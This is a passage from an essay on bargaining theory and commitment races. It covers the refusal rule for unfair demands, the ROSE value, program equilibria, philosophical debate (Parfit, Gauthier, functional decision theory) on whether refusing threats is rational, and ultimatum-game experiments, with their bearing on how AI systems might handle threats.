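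The refusal rule handles this much better. If Alice proposes her plan, Bob accepts with a probability just below 77 percent, so she expects just under 7.69 and he expects about 5.38. If Bob proposes 7.69 each, Alice accepts just under 91 percent of the time, and both expect almost 7. They also don't clash if they swap theories, because Alice would then claim 7.69 and Bob 7, which leaves something over. They clash when each agent holds the theory that favours it, which will sometimes happen by chance even if they chose their theories honestly, long before they met.

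### Trained systems that disagree about fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained systems follow different principles. In one of their games, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and the second gives each player 2. The first has the higher total, the second is better for whoever gets less, and a fair coin toss between them, which gives 3 and 1.5 on average, maximises the product of the payoffs. If the payoffs were symmetric, every impartial principle would recommend the same coin toss, which is why this disagreement doesn't show up in the Ultimatum Game.

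The researchers trained agents with two learning methods and then paired agents from different training runs. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game with one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse when both agents had learned the same principle and much worse when they had learned different ones. Some agents in the asymmetric coin game also mistook an opponent's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it, as in Kokotajlo's story but on a smaller scale.

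Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of principles it would accept. An agent that noticed its opponent following another principle on the list would pick again from the list instead of punishing. Coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no principle in common. But an agent willing to follow either of two principles ends up following whichever one a less flexible opponent insists on. Each agent therefore has a reason to shorten its list, and to do so early if others can see it.

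These agents were simple, knew each other's rewards, and chose among principles the researchers had written for them. The experiments show how the failure happens, but not how often more capable systems would run into it.

### Threatened with what, compared with what?

Parfit's definition of a threat also requires a baseline, because it depends on whether carrying out the statement would be worse for both sides.

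How the refusal rule applies to a strike depends on the baseline, even though the payoffs stay the same. Suppose a firm and its workers produce 10 a day together, and the workers get 3. The workers announce that they will stop work, which leaves both sides with nothing, unless they get 5. If the baseline is the existing wage, this is a threat, and the firm should give in less than 60 percent of the time, so that the workers expect less than the 3 they already have. If the baseline is that nobody works without an agreement, the workers are asking for an even split, and the firm should accept at once.

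Repossession is harder to classify than it seemed, because whether a bank's letter is a warning or a threat can depend on house prices. A bank that would repossess to get its money back is only giving a warning. But if prices fall until selling the house would no longer cover the bank's legal costs, the bank would repossess only to keep its other borrowers paying. By Parfit's test the letter is then a threat, although the borrower owes the same amount as before.

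One reader of Samin's guide to the refusal rule described taxes as a mixture of a willing trade, a solution to a collective action problem and a threat. Most taxpayers are probably better off than they would be with no government. But if the baseline is a world in which everyone else pays and the government leaves you alone, the demand for tax looks like a threat, because it relies on a punishment that harms both sides. Samin agreed that taxes are somewhat like a threat but doubted that they are unfair, since people generally want everyone to pay. Samin may well be right, but this answer uses fairness to choose the baseline, so the rule's two inputs, fairness and the baseline, are not independent.

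People rarely have to work this out themselves, because contracts, labour law and custom supply the baselines. Two AI systems from different developers might share no such customs.

### Baselines that reward threats

Letting the players choose the baseline makes things worse. In Nash's 1953 model, each player first picks a threat that it must carry out if bargaining fails. The two threats fix the disagreement point, and the players then divide the gains from avoiding it according to Nash's solution. The threats therefore determine how much each player gets, even though neither is carried out.

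In the earlier extortion example, Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000. If pressing it is the disagreement point, an agreement saves them $10,500 in total. If they split that saving evenly to be fair, Bob pays Alice $4,750, nearly half of his money, even though he would owe her nothing if she had no button.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022) discusses a similar scheme, the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, which applies to games in which the players can pay each other. Diffractor objects that the scheme encourages players to invent nastier ways of hurting each other, purely to improve their bargaining position.

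Diffractor's first remedy was to count only fallbacks that are equilibria, so that each player would want to stick to its part if talks failed. Alice wouldn't want to press the button if talks failed, so Bob doesn't have to concede anything to her. But many games have several equilibria. In Chicken, "Alice goes straight and Bob swerves" is an acceptable fallback, and so is the reverse, so the drivers would have to bargain over the fallback before anything else.

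One commenter also thought the remedy conflicted with updateless reasoning. An updateless agent can choose any policy for the case where talks fail, including a harsh one it would later regret, so its opponent can't dismiss that policy as a bluff. The commenter suggested using what actually happens when talks fail, but added that nobody can observe the conflicts they avoid.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's sequence *Unifying Bargaining* contains the most developed attempt to extend the thinking behind the refusal rule to games in general. It proposes the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value.

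In a simple case, one player acts and the other can only pay. Suppose Bob plans to build a shed. A shed on the north side of his land is worth $40 to him and nothing to Alice. On the south side, it is worth $30 to him and $50 to her. He could also burn down her barn, which would cost him $10 and her $100. Building on the south side has the highest combined value, so the only question is how much Alice should pay him to build there.

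Under the CoCo value, Alice pays $55, because burning the barn is Bob's best threat. If he couldn't burn it, she would pay $30. Under the ROSE value, she pays $10 in both cases, which only makes up for the north side. Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only answer in such games that meets five conditions. Three of them are that nobody gets less than they could secure alone, that the players waste nothing, and that Bob gains nothing by bringing a gun to the negotiations if he doesn't value shooting Alice for its own sake.

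When both players can act, Diffractor imagines giving one of them the initiative. Suppose Alice has it. She picks an action on the assumption that Bob will do what is best for himself, and she pays him just enough to do whatever maximises their total payoff instead. Bob then proposes that they switch to the plan with the highest total payoff, guaranteeing Alice the amount she would have got and keeping the rest. A player's ROSE value is the average of what she gets with the initiative and without it.

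In Chicken, if we treat the payoffs as money, the driver with the initiative goes straight and gets 1 while the other gets −1. Both ROSE values are therefore 0, as if the drivers had tossed a coin.

Diffractor connects this to the refusal rule. If each driver takes the self-serving view that the fair outcome is the one where she has the initiative, and refuses to let the other get more than that outcome would give them, both end up with −1. The ROSE value starts from this result and divides the gains from avoiding it equally, which brings both drivers to 0.

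For games with more than two players, Diffractor averages over every possible order of initiative. An earlier version of the formula failed in a game where one player is a bomb in a house that prefers to explode unless somebody pays it a dollar, because the formula gave the bomb less than it would get by exploding. The final version guarantees all players at least what they could secure alone, and the values always add up to the highest possible total. Giving every player a free button that destroys other players' payoffs doesn't change the values.

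### What the ROSE value leaves open

That last guarantee covers buttons that do the same damage whatever the victim does, but most threats are conditional. Suppose Alice can divert a stream so that a shed on the north side would be worth only $20 to Bob. Under the ROSE value, she then pays $5 for the south side instead of $10. A worse flood wouldn't lower the price further, so Alice gains by making the threat but not by making it worse. Diffractor later reported finding a different solution that provably avoids this problem, though a lot of work remained.

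The baseline problem also returns in a new form. One reader described a baker who has already made a loaf and will throw it away if Alice doesn't buy it. By the ROSE value she owes him one cent, which doesn't cover the $1 he spent on ingredients. If he had phoned her before buying them, she would have agreed to pay $1.01. The agents therefore have to decide which moment to use as the baseline, and an agent that can make that choice alone can set the price.

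Where players can't pay each other, Diffractor uses the trade-off between their payoffs at the chosen outcome as an exchange rate. In the joint project this gives Alice 5 and Bob 8.5, the same as a coin toss between her favourite plan and his. This is a third answer to what is fair, and it gives Bob more than either of the others. It has an advantage when somebody tampers with the disagreement point, for example if Bob finds a way to make Alice lose 100 when negotiation fails.

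| Solution | Alice and Bob get, if failure gives both 0 | Alice and Bob get, if failure costs Alice 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10 and 7 | 0 and 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7.69 and 7.69 | 2.33 and 9.30 |
| ROSE | 5 and 8.5 | 5 and 8.5 |

Under Nash's solution, Alice's share falls from the most she could hope for to nothing, while the ROSE outcome stays the same. But if Bob considers the ROSE outcome fair and Alice still believes in Nash's solution, then when she demands 10, he will accept less than half the time. So an agent with a better theory of fairness can waste more than an agent with a worse one if its opponent hasn't adopted the better theory.

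Some games also have several ROSE outcomes. Diffractor suggested that the players bargain over which to use, then bargain again over whatever remains in dispute. Diffractor expected the disagreement to shrink quickly but hadn't proved it. One reader asked what would stop an obstinate player from making threats during this bargaining too. Diffractor answered that you can at least make sure such a player doesn't gain by it, which applies the refusal rule again.

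Another commenter saw the ROSE value as a possible norm for agents to agree to follow, largely separate from decision theory. Diffractor listed deriving the ROSE value from simpler assumptions about agents as an open question. Dai wanted a decision theory that produces Yudkowsky's behaviour, and the ROSE value doesn't provide one.

### Hidden demands and second chances

The refusal rule is also easier to apply in the Ultimatum Game than in other games because the responder sees exactly what the proposer is asking for and the proposer gets only one try.

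*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a player who claims resources and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly. Conflict then sometimes happens even if both players know each other's preferences perfectly, and it becomes more likely as the responder's view gets worse. Repeating the game can deter aggressive claims if the claimant knows what the responder saw, but deterrence may be impossible if she doesn't.

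A small error rate can stop the refusal rule from deterring unfair demands. Suppose Alice can demand 5 or 6 out of 10, and Bob mistakes one for the other 10 percent of the time. If he accepts what looks like a demand for 6 with probability 5/6, she expects 5.1 from demanding 6 and about 4.92 from demanding 5. To deter her, he has to accept an apparent 6 less than about 80 percent of the time, and he will then turn down about one fair demand in fifty.

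Yudkowsky had warned in 2013 that the rule must account for the other side's outside opportunities, including second chances. Suppose Alice demands 6 and, if refused, can make the same demand of a second responder who follows the same rule. She then expects about 5.83, well above the 5 she would get by being fair. To remove this advantage, each responder has to know how many others Alice can try.

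### Programs that can enforce any agreement

Agents that can read each other's code might avoid these difficulties, since they can make any agreement binding. Tennenholtz (2004) proved in *Program Equilibrium* that such agents can make any outcome an equilibrium if they can reach it by randomising independently and it gives each of them at least the minimum the others could hold them to. They do this by adapting the copy-checking program from the Prisoner's Dilemma. The adapted program plays its part in the chosen outcome if all the programs match, and otherwise helps to hold whoever switched programs to that minimum.

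*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends this to outcomes that need a shared coin toss. In one of its games, two players can each fight or relinquish. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both relinquish, while a lone fighter gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. If they randomise independently with the same probability, they can average at most 3.125 each. If they toss a coin to decide who fights, they average 5 each.

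Neither player would trust a coin that the other controls, so the paper uses lotteries that they control jointly. For example, each player's device could contain a 0 or a 1, with Alice fighting if the digits match and Bob fighting if they don't. As long as one player picks a digit at random, the other can't shift the odds.

Kalai and colleagues also had to prevent circular commitments. If two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. They avoid this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment, not on the resulting action. Players can also play the original game without committing to anything. Under these rules, they conclude, "the potential of voluntary conditional commitments is essentially unlimited".

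In the joint project, either player can hold the other to zero by refusing every plan, so matching programs can make Nash's outcome stable, as well as the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, the ROSE outcome, a plan that gives Alice nothing, and one that wastes nearly everything and leaves each player with 0.01. These results are called folk theorems. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, they show which outcomes agents could settle on but not which one to choose, and that choice is the difficulty in a commitment race.

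Later papers cover more kinds of games. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008), payoffs shrink the longer programs run. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) proves a folk theorem for players with private information.

Tennenholtz's construction also requires the players to have already solved the selection problem, because they must submit the same program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls such equilibria "extremely fragile", because a trivial difference in the code breaks them.

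In the preliminary paper *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) argues that a well-designed commitment protocol can always lead to an efficient outcome. But agents in a commitment race may have nobody to design such a protocol for them. The three "fair" outcomes of the joint project are also all efficient, so efficiency is not enough to choose among them.

### What an impossibility proof would need

None of this shows that a general solution is impossible. Even where a folk theorem holds, every agent could expect the same equilibrium. "Always use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution" is a workable rule for the joint project, and two agents who both follow it lose nothing. To prove Dai's doubt correct, somebody would have to specify what a solution must do and show that no rule can do it all.

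One small result concerns the CoCo value, the only rule that meets a certain list of attractive conditions. It rewards threats, so any rule that resists threats must give up at least one of those conditions. Diffractor gives up the condition that having more options never hurts a player. Judging by Chicken, this isn't much of a loss. If Alice's car came without a steering wheel, through no fault of hers, Bob should swerve. If she then gets a wheel, he can reasonably ask her to swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves her worse off.

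A proof that no rule works in general would have to account for beliefs as well as payoffs, by showing that under every possible rule, agents with realistic beliefs about each other either destroy a large part of what they are bargaining over or have a reason to commit early to something else. Nobody has proved anything like that.

To prove that the refusal rule extends to other games, someone would have to supply a fair outcome and a baseline for every game, and show that small disagreements about them cause only small losses. In the joint project, agents using the rule lose the deal about 9, 23 or 50 percent of the time, depending on which theories of fairness they hold and who makes the proposal. The hardest step would be to show that an agent should adopt the common rule when it could adopt a version that slightly favours it, and better axioms for fairness wouldn't help with that.

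## Is it rational to refuse a threat that will be carried out?

Even when everyone agrees about what is fair, the refusal rule sometimes requires an agent to knowingly make itself worse off, such as by turning down $4 and getting nothing. Most people in this debate accept that an agent can benefit from being disposed to refuse. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether the refusal itself is then rational, or only an unfortunate side effect of a useful disposition.

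The answer matters for commitment races because a rational agent that can refuse a threat when the time comes has less reason to hurry to commit. If a rational agent instead gives in whenever giving in is better from that point on, it has to bind itself before anyone threatens it, and it will want to do so early.

### Threats on a desert island

Parfit starts from what he calls the Self-interest Theory, according to which it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. He imagines that everyone acts on this theory and is transparent, meaning that nobody can lie convincingly. Alice would then benefit from becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out her threats, even when doing so is worse for her. She would still make only threats she expected to benefit from. Since others could see that she meant them, she could demand the largest share of whatever they produced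 together, or even enslave people by threatening to destroy everyone.

Parfit thinks people should respond to threat-fulfillers by becoming threat-ignorers, who ignore threats even when they know that doing so will be worse for them. Alice would lose by threatening a transparent threat-ignorer, because she would end up carrying out the threat. Suppose Bob can't become a threat-ignorer unless he believes that ignoring threats is always rational. According to the Self-interest Theory, he should then make himself believe it, perhaps by paying a hypnotist who also makes him forget why he came. But it doesn't follow that the belief is true, as Parfit shows with a story.

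Alice and Bob share a desert island. (In the original they are "you" and "I".) Alice has a bomb that could blow up the island, and she forces Bob to work for her by regularly threatening to set it off. Killing her wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless she keeps dialling a secret number. Bob ends his slavery by visibly turning himself into someone who ignores threats. Later, Alice forgets for a moment that he has changed, and says she will blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut he has just picked. Bob knows that she will do it, but he refuses, and they both die.

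Parfit concludes that it was rational for Bob to change himself but irrational for him to refuse, since refusing was disastrous for him and better for nobody. He doesn't call Bob himself irrational, because it was rational for Bob to acquire the belief he acted on. Parfit also argues on purely logical grounds that the Self-interest Theory can't support this belief. If the theory is true, the belief is false, because the two are incompatible. If the theory is false, its implication that Bob should adopt the belief is no evidence for the belief, just as a false theory implying that people should think the Earth is flat would be no evidence about the Earth.

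Suppose a free life is worth 100 to Bob, slavery is worth 1 and death 0, and there is a 1 percent chance that Alice will forget. Becoming a threat-ignorer is then worth 99 to him, and not changing is worth 1. Once she has forgotten, refusing is worth 0 and handing over the coconut is worth at least 1. Bob would like to ignore threats except when Alice actually makes one, but she would see the exception and enslave him again. Parfit's opponents can accept all these figures but disagree with him about which ones determine whether Bob's refusal is rational.

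The refusal rule would make this disaster much rarer, because Alice is risking her life for very little. If the coconut is worth 1 to her and her life is worth 1,000, Bob can hand over the coconut 999 times in 1,000 and she will still lose slightly on average. (If she demanded labour worth 500 to her, he would have to refuse more than a third of the time.) But in the rare case where the dice come up "refuse", Bob still has to decide whether to actually refuse, and the same argument applies.

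The story also contains a small commitment race. Bob can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, but only because Alice has "foolishly" not already threatened to ignore any such change in him. If she had, the change might have killed him at once.

### Intending to retaliate and intending to drink poison

A state that tries to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate faces the same puzzle, because after an attack, retaliation would only add to the harm. Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), put the puzzle in moral terms. If the defenders know that retaliating would be wrong, their intention to retaliate seems evil, yet it may prevent serious offences without harming anyone. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), described the paradox as the incredible result that it may be right to form the intention but wrong to fulfil it.

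One escape is to say that forming the intention is wrong after all. David Gauthier took the other in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), arguing that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to act on it. Dworkin made a similar claim about morality in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), where he held that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. He contrasted this with the view of Kavka and Lewis, who treat making a threat and carrying it out as logically independent questions.

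Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the same problem without an enemy. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will give you $1 million at midnight if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserable for a day but do no lasting harm. By eight o'clock you either have the money or you don't, so drinking gains you nothing. Kavka thought drinking could not be rational. But if you know this at midnight, you can't sincerely intend to drink, and you don't get the million.

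Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks that you should drink the toxin. Suppose you could convince the scholar that you will drink by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. For $1 million, that would be well worth it. Deciding to drink, and then drinking, gets you the same money without the night on the couch. If rationality rules this out, he argues, a rational person has to find a way around her own rationality to get what she wants, and he would rather change the account of rationality.

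The two sides disagree about whether an act can be judged separately from the way of deliberating that led to it. Gauthier imagines an objector, who he says might be Parfit, arguing that an act can come from a useful way of deliberating and still be the wrong act, just as a belief can be useful and still be false. Gauthier replies that acts have no standard comparable to truth. In his view, an agent's way of deliberating should serve her aims, and it does this partly by opening up opportunities, as when someone who would drink the toxin can get the million. He admits that the objector's position is consistent, and claims only to offer an alternative that doesn't defeat itself.

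### Why promises pass and threats usually fail

In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) notes that Gauthier's arguments rely on situations where an agent does best to intend an act but not to perform it. By 1994, Gauthier no longer thought that a rational intention was enough to justify the act. Under his revised test, keeping a commitment that has become costly is rational only if the agent expects to end up better off than if she had never made one.

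His main example is a farmer whose crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour will help with the harvest only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he would lose nothing by breaking his word. The farmer should still return the help, because he is better off exchanging help than harvesting alone, and he couldn't have sincerely promised to return it if he had planned to break his word.

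Threats usually fail this test. Suppose two farmers share a lane, and one threatens to stop maintaining it if the other stops helping. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer without a usable lane. If he had made no threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to losing it. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent could not sincerely make such a threat, and acknowledged that this undercut his own earlier defence of deterrence.

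He made an exception for threats that are part of a policy. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. But the exception doesn't cover what he calls apocalyptic threats, because carrying one out would leave the threatener worse off than if it had never had the policy.

Gauthier says little about refusing threats, but his test can be applied to it. Suppose twenty proposers in turn each offer Bob a share of $10, and he is known for rejecting every unfair offer. Nineteen offer him $5 and one mistakenly offers $1. He refuses the dollar and ends up with $95. Without the policy, all twenty would have offered $1 and he would have had $20, so refusing is rational. If he meets only one proposer and she mistakenly offers $1, refusing leaves him with nothing instead of $1, so it fails the test. Refusing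 to hand over the coconut also fails if Alice forgets soon after Bob has freed himself. The revised theory therefore supports refusal in repeated dealings with modest stakes, but not in a single encounter where everything is at stake, which is the case that mostly worries Kokotajlo.

Gauthier suggests that it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting would-be threateners, and that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people. This is close to Yudkowsky's view, but Gauthier did not develop the idea.

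### A rescue party and some burnt manuscripts

Gauthier at first accepted that Bob should refuse and die, writing "We are unmoved". He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. In response, Parfit (2001) changed the story in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Suppose that being a threat-ignorer once saved Bob's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has clearly been good for Bob, so by Gauthier's test he should keep the coconut and be killed just before his rescue. Parfit sees no reason for Bob to act on a disposition that is about to get him killed merely because it once helped him.

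Gauthier could require the disposition to be useful when the agent acts. That would let Bob hand over the coconut, but it would also let the farmer break his word, since being trustworthy is no use to him once his own crops are harvested.

Parfit's other main example adapts a case of Schelling's. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so that threats no longer work on him. While mad, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it results from a useful disposition.

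This is a good objection to judging acts by dispositions in general, but it has less force against refusing threats. Burning the manuscripts plays no part in deterring the robber, whereas Bob's disposition protects him only if Alice expects him to refuse. Parfit would answer that Alice's expectation protects Bob but his actual refusal does not, because he has to refuse only if deterrence has failed, and by then it is too late to deter her.

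MacIntosh (2013) argues that even Gauthier's theories, correctly applied, approve only the acts that the orthodox theory approves, so they make neither assurances nor threats rational. He proposes a new theory rather than returning to the orthodox one, because he thinks any theory that calls the intention to carry out an assurance or threat irrational leads to contradictions.

Judging each act by its consequences leaves even unselfish people open to exploitation. In Johan Gustafsson's dialogue *Bentham's Mugging* (2022), a mugger gets money from a utilitarian, who cares equally about everyone's welfare, by threatening to injure himself. Parfit's general reply to such cases is that if people who always aim at the best consequences bring about worse ones, they ought to change their dispositions, and a theory that implies this does not refute itself. But this helps the utilitarian only if he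 changes before the mugger arrives.

### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even if she would choose differently when looking at a later step alone. She doesn't need a drug or a penalty clause to make her follow the plan.

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys the arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some are based on the idea that it is rational not to reopen a question you have settled. Others, such as Gauthier's, are based on the idea that it is rational to act on a way of deliberating if that way is beneficial. Andreou suggests that if these arguments succeed, spending resources to remove or penalise your other options may be needlessly roundabout, and only irresolute people would need to do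 it.

Andreou also thinks that the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating may be too simple. You can evaluate either one as a whole or as it unfolds through time, and if you judge both the same way, the verdicts won't conflict. This suggests that Bob's refusal looks irrational because Parfit judges his disposition over a lifetime and his refusal at one moment. Parfit could accept this and still say that when Bob refuses, he can affect only what happens next.

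Many of Andreou's examples concern cooperation and self-control. Someone saving for retirement may prefer, on every payday, to spend the money now and start saving next time, but she ends up better off if she sticks to her plan than if she never saves. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help also ends up better off, but Bob doesn't if he refuses once Alice has demanded the coconut. It is often sensible not to reopen a question, because thinking again takes effort or invites temptation, but neither reason justifies Bob in refusing when he will die for it. Resoluteness is therefore easier to defend for promises than for refusals.

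### Judging the decision procedure

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares offered a different defence in their 2017 paper on functional decision theory, one of the logical decision theories. Like the others, this theory counts Bob's readiness to refuse in his favour if Alice predicted it before deciding whether to threaten him. By the same reasoning, an agent that follows the theory drinks the toxin if the scholar works out people's intentions by predicting what they will do.

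This gives Bob a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on loyalty to an old plan. But it can lead to very strange choices, as in a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. A long-dead predictor has left you two boxes, and you must take one. Taking the right-hand box covers your house in glitter, which takes hours to clean. The left-hand box is empty if the predictor expected you to take it, but contains a bomb if he expected you to take the other. You can see the bomb in the left-hand box. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times.

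Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box, even though the agent will burn to death. MacAskill and other critics regard this recommendation as a decisive objection to the theory. Defenders point out that an agent who would take the left-hand box even after seeing a bomb in it will almost certainly find it empty, and avoid the cleaning too. As on the island, a policy that does very well on average requires a terrible act in the one case where the prediction fails.

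The theory recommends refusing a threat only if the threatener's choice depends on the victim's. In Parfit's story, Alice makes her threat because she forgets. If she would have forgotten whatever Bob was like, refusing doesn't protect him, and under the theory, as in Parfit's view, he should give her the coconut. If she might be pretending, or would be more careless around people who give in, he has a reason to refuse. Bob therefore has to know why she made the threat, just as Samin's driver has to know who sent the boulder. The same difficulty arises if an opponent committed before learning anything about Bob, unless her expectations were based on agents who reason as he does.

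### Keeping faith with an earlier self

A recent proposal tries to avoid the dispute by separating rational choice from keeping commitments. Almost everyone agrees that it is rational to bind yourself in advance if doing so will prevent a threat. Under this proposal, an agent should therefore make one general commitment, as soon as possible, to act in whatever way it would have been good to bind itself to act. Functional decision theory then describes what this commitment requires. The agent refuses a threat out of something like loyalty to its past self, even if refusing would not be rational on its own.

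Parfit could accept this, since he agreed that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally. The proposal's author doesn't think it is ultimately the right account, but hopes it makes the recommendations easier to understand. Whether a person could really keep such a commitment even if it meant dying remains a question for psychology.

In a commitment race, the proposal still leaves the agent exploitable until it makes the commitment. The agent also has to decide what would have been good to commit to, and the answer depends on which earlier beliefs it uses. Soto raised the same problem for updateless decision theory.

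### When an agent has to bind itself

If Parfit is right, a rational agent that is still free to choose will give in to any threat it believes will be carried out, when giving in is less bad than the threatened harm. To refuse, it needs something that removes the choice or changes how it will choose, such as a drug, a hypnotist or a change to its own code. The game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour similarly thought Gauthier's 1984 theory sensible only when precommitments ensure that the retaliator will carry out its threats. The agent has to arrange its precommitment before anyone threatens it, and preferably before its opponents have committed themselves to ignoring it, so it still has a reason to race.

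If functional decision theory or Gauthier's original view is right, Bob may be able to wait until someone threatens him and then refuse, as long as others can tell in advance that he will. He would then have no defensive reason to hurry. But Gauthier's original argument defended carrying out threats, so it would help Alice just as much. If she had good reason to intend to demand 9 and punish refusal, she could follow through without a device, and two agents like her could still ruin each other. Gauthier's later test rules out sincere apocalyptic threats, but by the same reasoning Bob can't sincerely plan to refuse one if he would lose more by refusing than his whole policy of refusal could gain him.

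Whether refusal is rational may matter less to an agent's designer than whether the agent will keep refusing after it has thought about the question. Parfit assumed that Bob could not become a threat-ignorer without believing that ignoring threats is rational. An agent that had learned to refuse might start giving in if it were later persuaded by Parfit's argument, and an opponent who foresaw this would have a reason to threaten it.

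## How people and AI systems respond to threats in practice

Kokotajlo expects people and AI systems to have evolved or learned defences against exploitation, and he bases his hopes more on that history than on a theory of rationality. He thinks people handle threats tolerably well and that AI systems will probably do better.

Dai asked in reply whether humans aren't "kind of terrible at this". He wrote that many people give in to empty threats such as hell, that the heroes of popular films give in to threats, and that governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often. He also mentioned Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if he expected you to take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. Most philosophers seem inclined to take both boxes, because their choice can't change whether the million is there. By the same reasoning, a victim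 should give in once a threatener has committed herself.

If AI systems learn from people how to handle threats, or leave such decisions to people, Dai expected them to be about as incompetent as people. They could do even worse, because many future threats will be unlike anything in human evolution or history. He saw some hope in AI safety researchers, who more often take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem and might steer AI systems toward intuitions like their own.

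Kokotajlo conceded much of this. He answered that humans are pretty bad at handling threats, yet society exists and mostly functions. If AI systems no more competent than humans took over the world, he thinks they would most likely squabble, perhaps fight here and there, and eventually settle on norms and a stable government. He agreed that people will probably handle unfamiliar threats worse than familiar ones, and that a system that defers to people will do only about as well as they do, though one that learns from them could in principle do better. If AI does lead to a really nasty conflict on Earth, he thinks there is a good chance that deference to humans will be the reason.

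Dai's examples are anecdotes, and the society Kokotajlo describes may function more because of the police than because people are good at refusing threats. Experiments can partly separate these two explanations, because players in a laboratory can't rely on the police.

### Offers that people turn down

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers on the game. On average, proposers offered 40.4 percent of the money, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. Three quarters of the results came from people playing for the first or only time, so most responders had no reputation to build. Narrow consequentialists would have accepted any positive offer, so the responders who rejected one had some defence of the kind Kokotajlo describes.

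By coincidence, the refusal rule gives almost the same figure. A responder who considers an even split fair should reject an offer of 40.4 percent just over 16.1 percent of the time. But this calculation treats every offer as equal to the average. If half the proposers offered an even split and the rest offered 30 percent, the rule would predict rejections only about 14 percent of the time. People refuse about as often as the rule requires, but this doesn't show that they follow it.

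People reject very low offers more often than they would under the rule. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, most responders reject offers of 20 percent or less. Under the rule, they would reject a 20 percent offer only about 38 percent of the time. If more than half of responders reject that offer, the proposer can expect less than 4 out of 10 and would do better by offering an even split.

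Responders were less willing to accept an offer when they had to state their minimum before seeing it. An updateless agent always decides this way, so an AI system that can bind itself in advance might refuse more firmly than the average figures suggest. Oosterbeek and colleagues mention another explanation for the responders' behavior, which is that asking people for a minimum makes them think more about fairness.

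Responders' behaviour also differed between regions of the world, but proposers' behaviour didn't. If proposers had accurately predicted how responders would behave, their offers would probably have differed too. This gives some support to DiGiovanni's worry that an agent may fix its demand with the wrong opponent in mind, although there were few results from most countries.

### When refusing is expensive

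The median sum at stake in these experiments was $10, so a typical refusal cost a few dollars. Under the refusal rule, you should accept an offer of, say, 20 percent equally often whether the total is $10 or $10 million, because the proposer's temptation to make a low offer grows along with what you lose by refusing it.

People tend to reject fewer offers in ultimatum games when the stakes are higher. Oosterbeek and colleagues found this pattern, though several experiments designed to test large stakes had found only modest changes. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) used much larger stakes than earlier experiments and a design that produced many low offers. The rejection rate approached zero as the stakes rose.

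This result is the strongest laboratory evidence for Dai's side. If responders accept a 20 percent offer 95 times in 100, for example, a proposer dividing 10 units expects to keep 7.6 by making that offer and 5 by splitting evenly. Refusing unfair offers therefore fails as a defence when the stakes are high, which is when Kokotajlo most needs it to work. The result also suggests that many refusals come from a dislike of unfairness that people act on when they have little to lose, rather than from a policy of making greed unprofitable.

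An AI system that closely copied human behaviour might copy this weakness too, but one that had bound itself while the stakes were still hypothetical would not face the same temptation. The Ultimatum Game experiments also don't test how people respond when they could lose something they already have, as the victim of a threat usually could. Responders who refuse an offer in the game give up a windfall instead.

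### When players can bind themselves

Models of commitment often predict greedy demands and frequent clashes. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested what people do when a computer makes their commitments irrevocable. In each of 16 rounds, 288 students in Jena formed new pairs, and each pair bargained over how to divide €12. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

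One group played an ordinary Ultimatum Game. In a second group, the responder could first commit to rejecting anything below some amount, and the proposer saw this commitment before making an offer. In a third, both players could commit at the same time, before learning what the other had done. If players care only about money, the responder should commit to €10 in the second group, leaving the proposer with the €2 he could get anyway. The researchers predicted the same for the third group, because a proposer gains nothing by committing when he can wait and adapt his offer.

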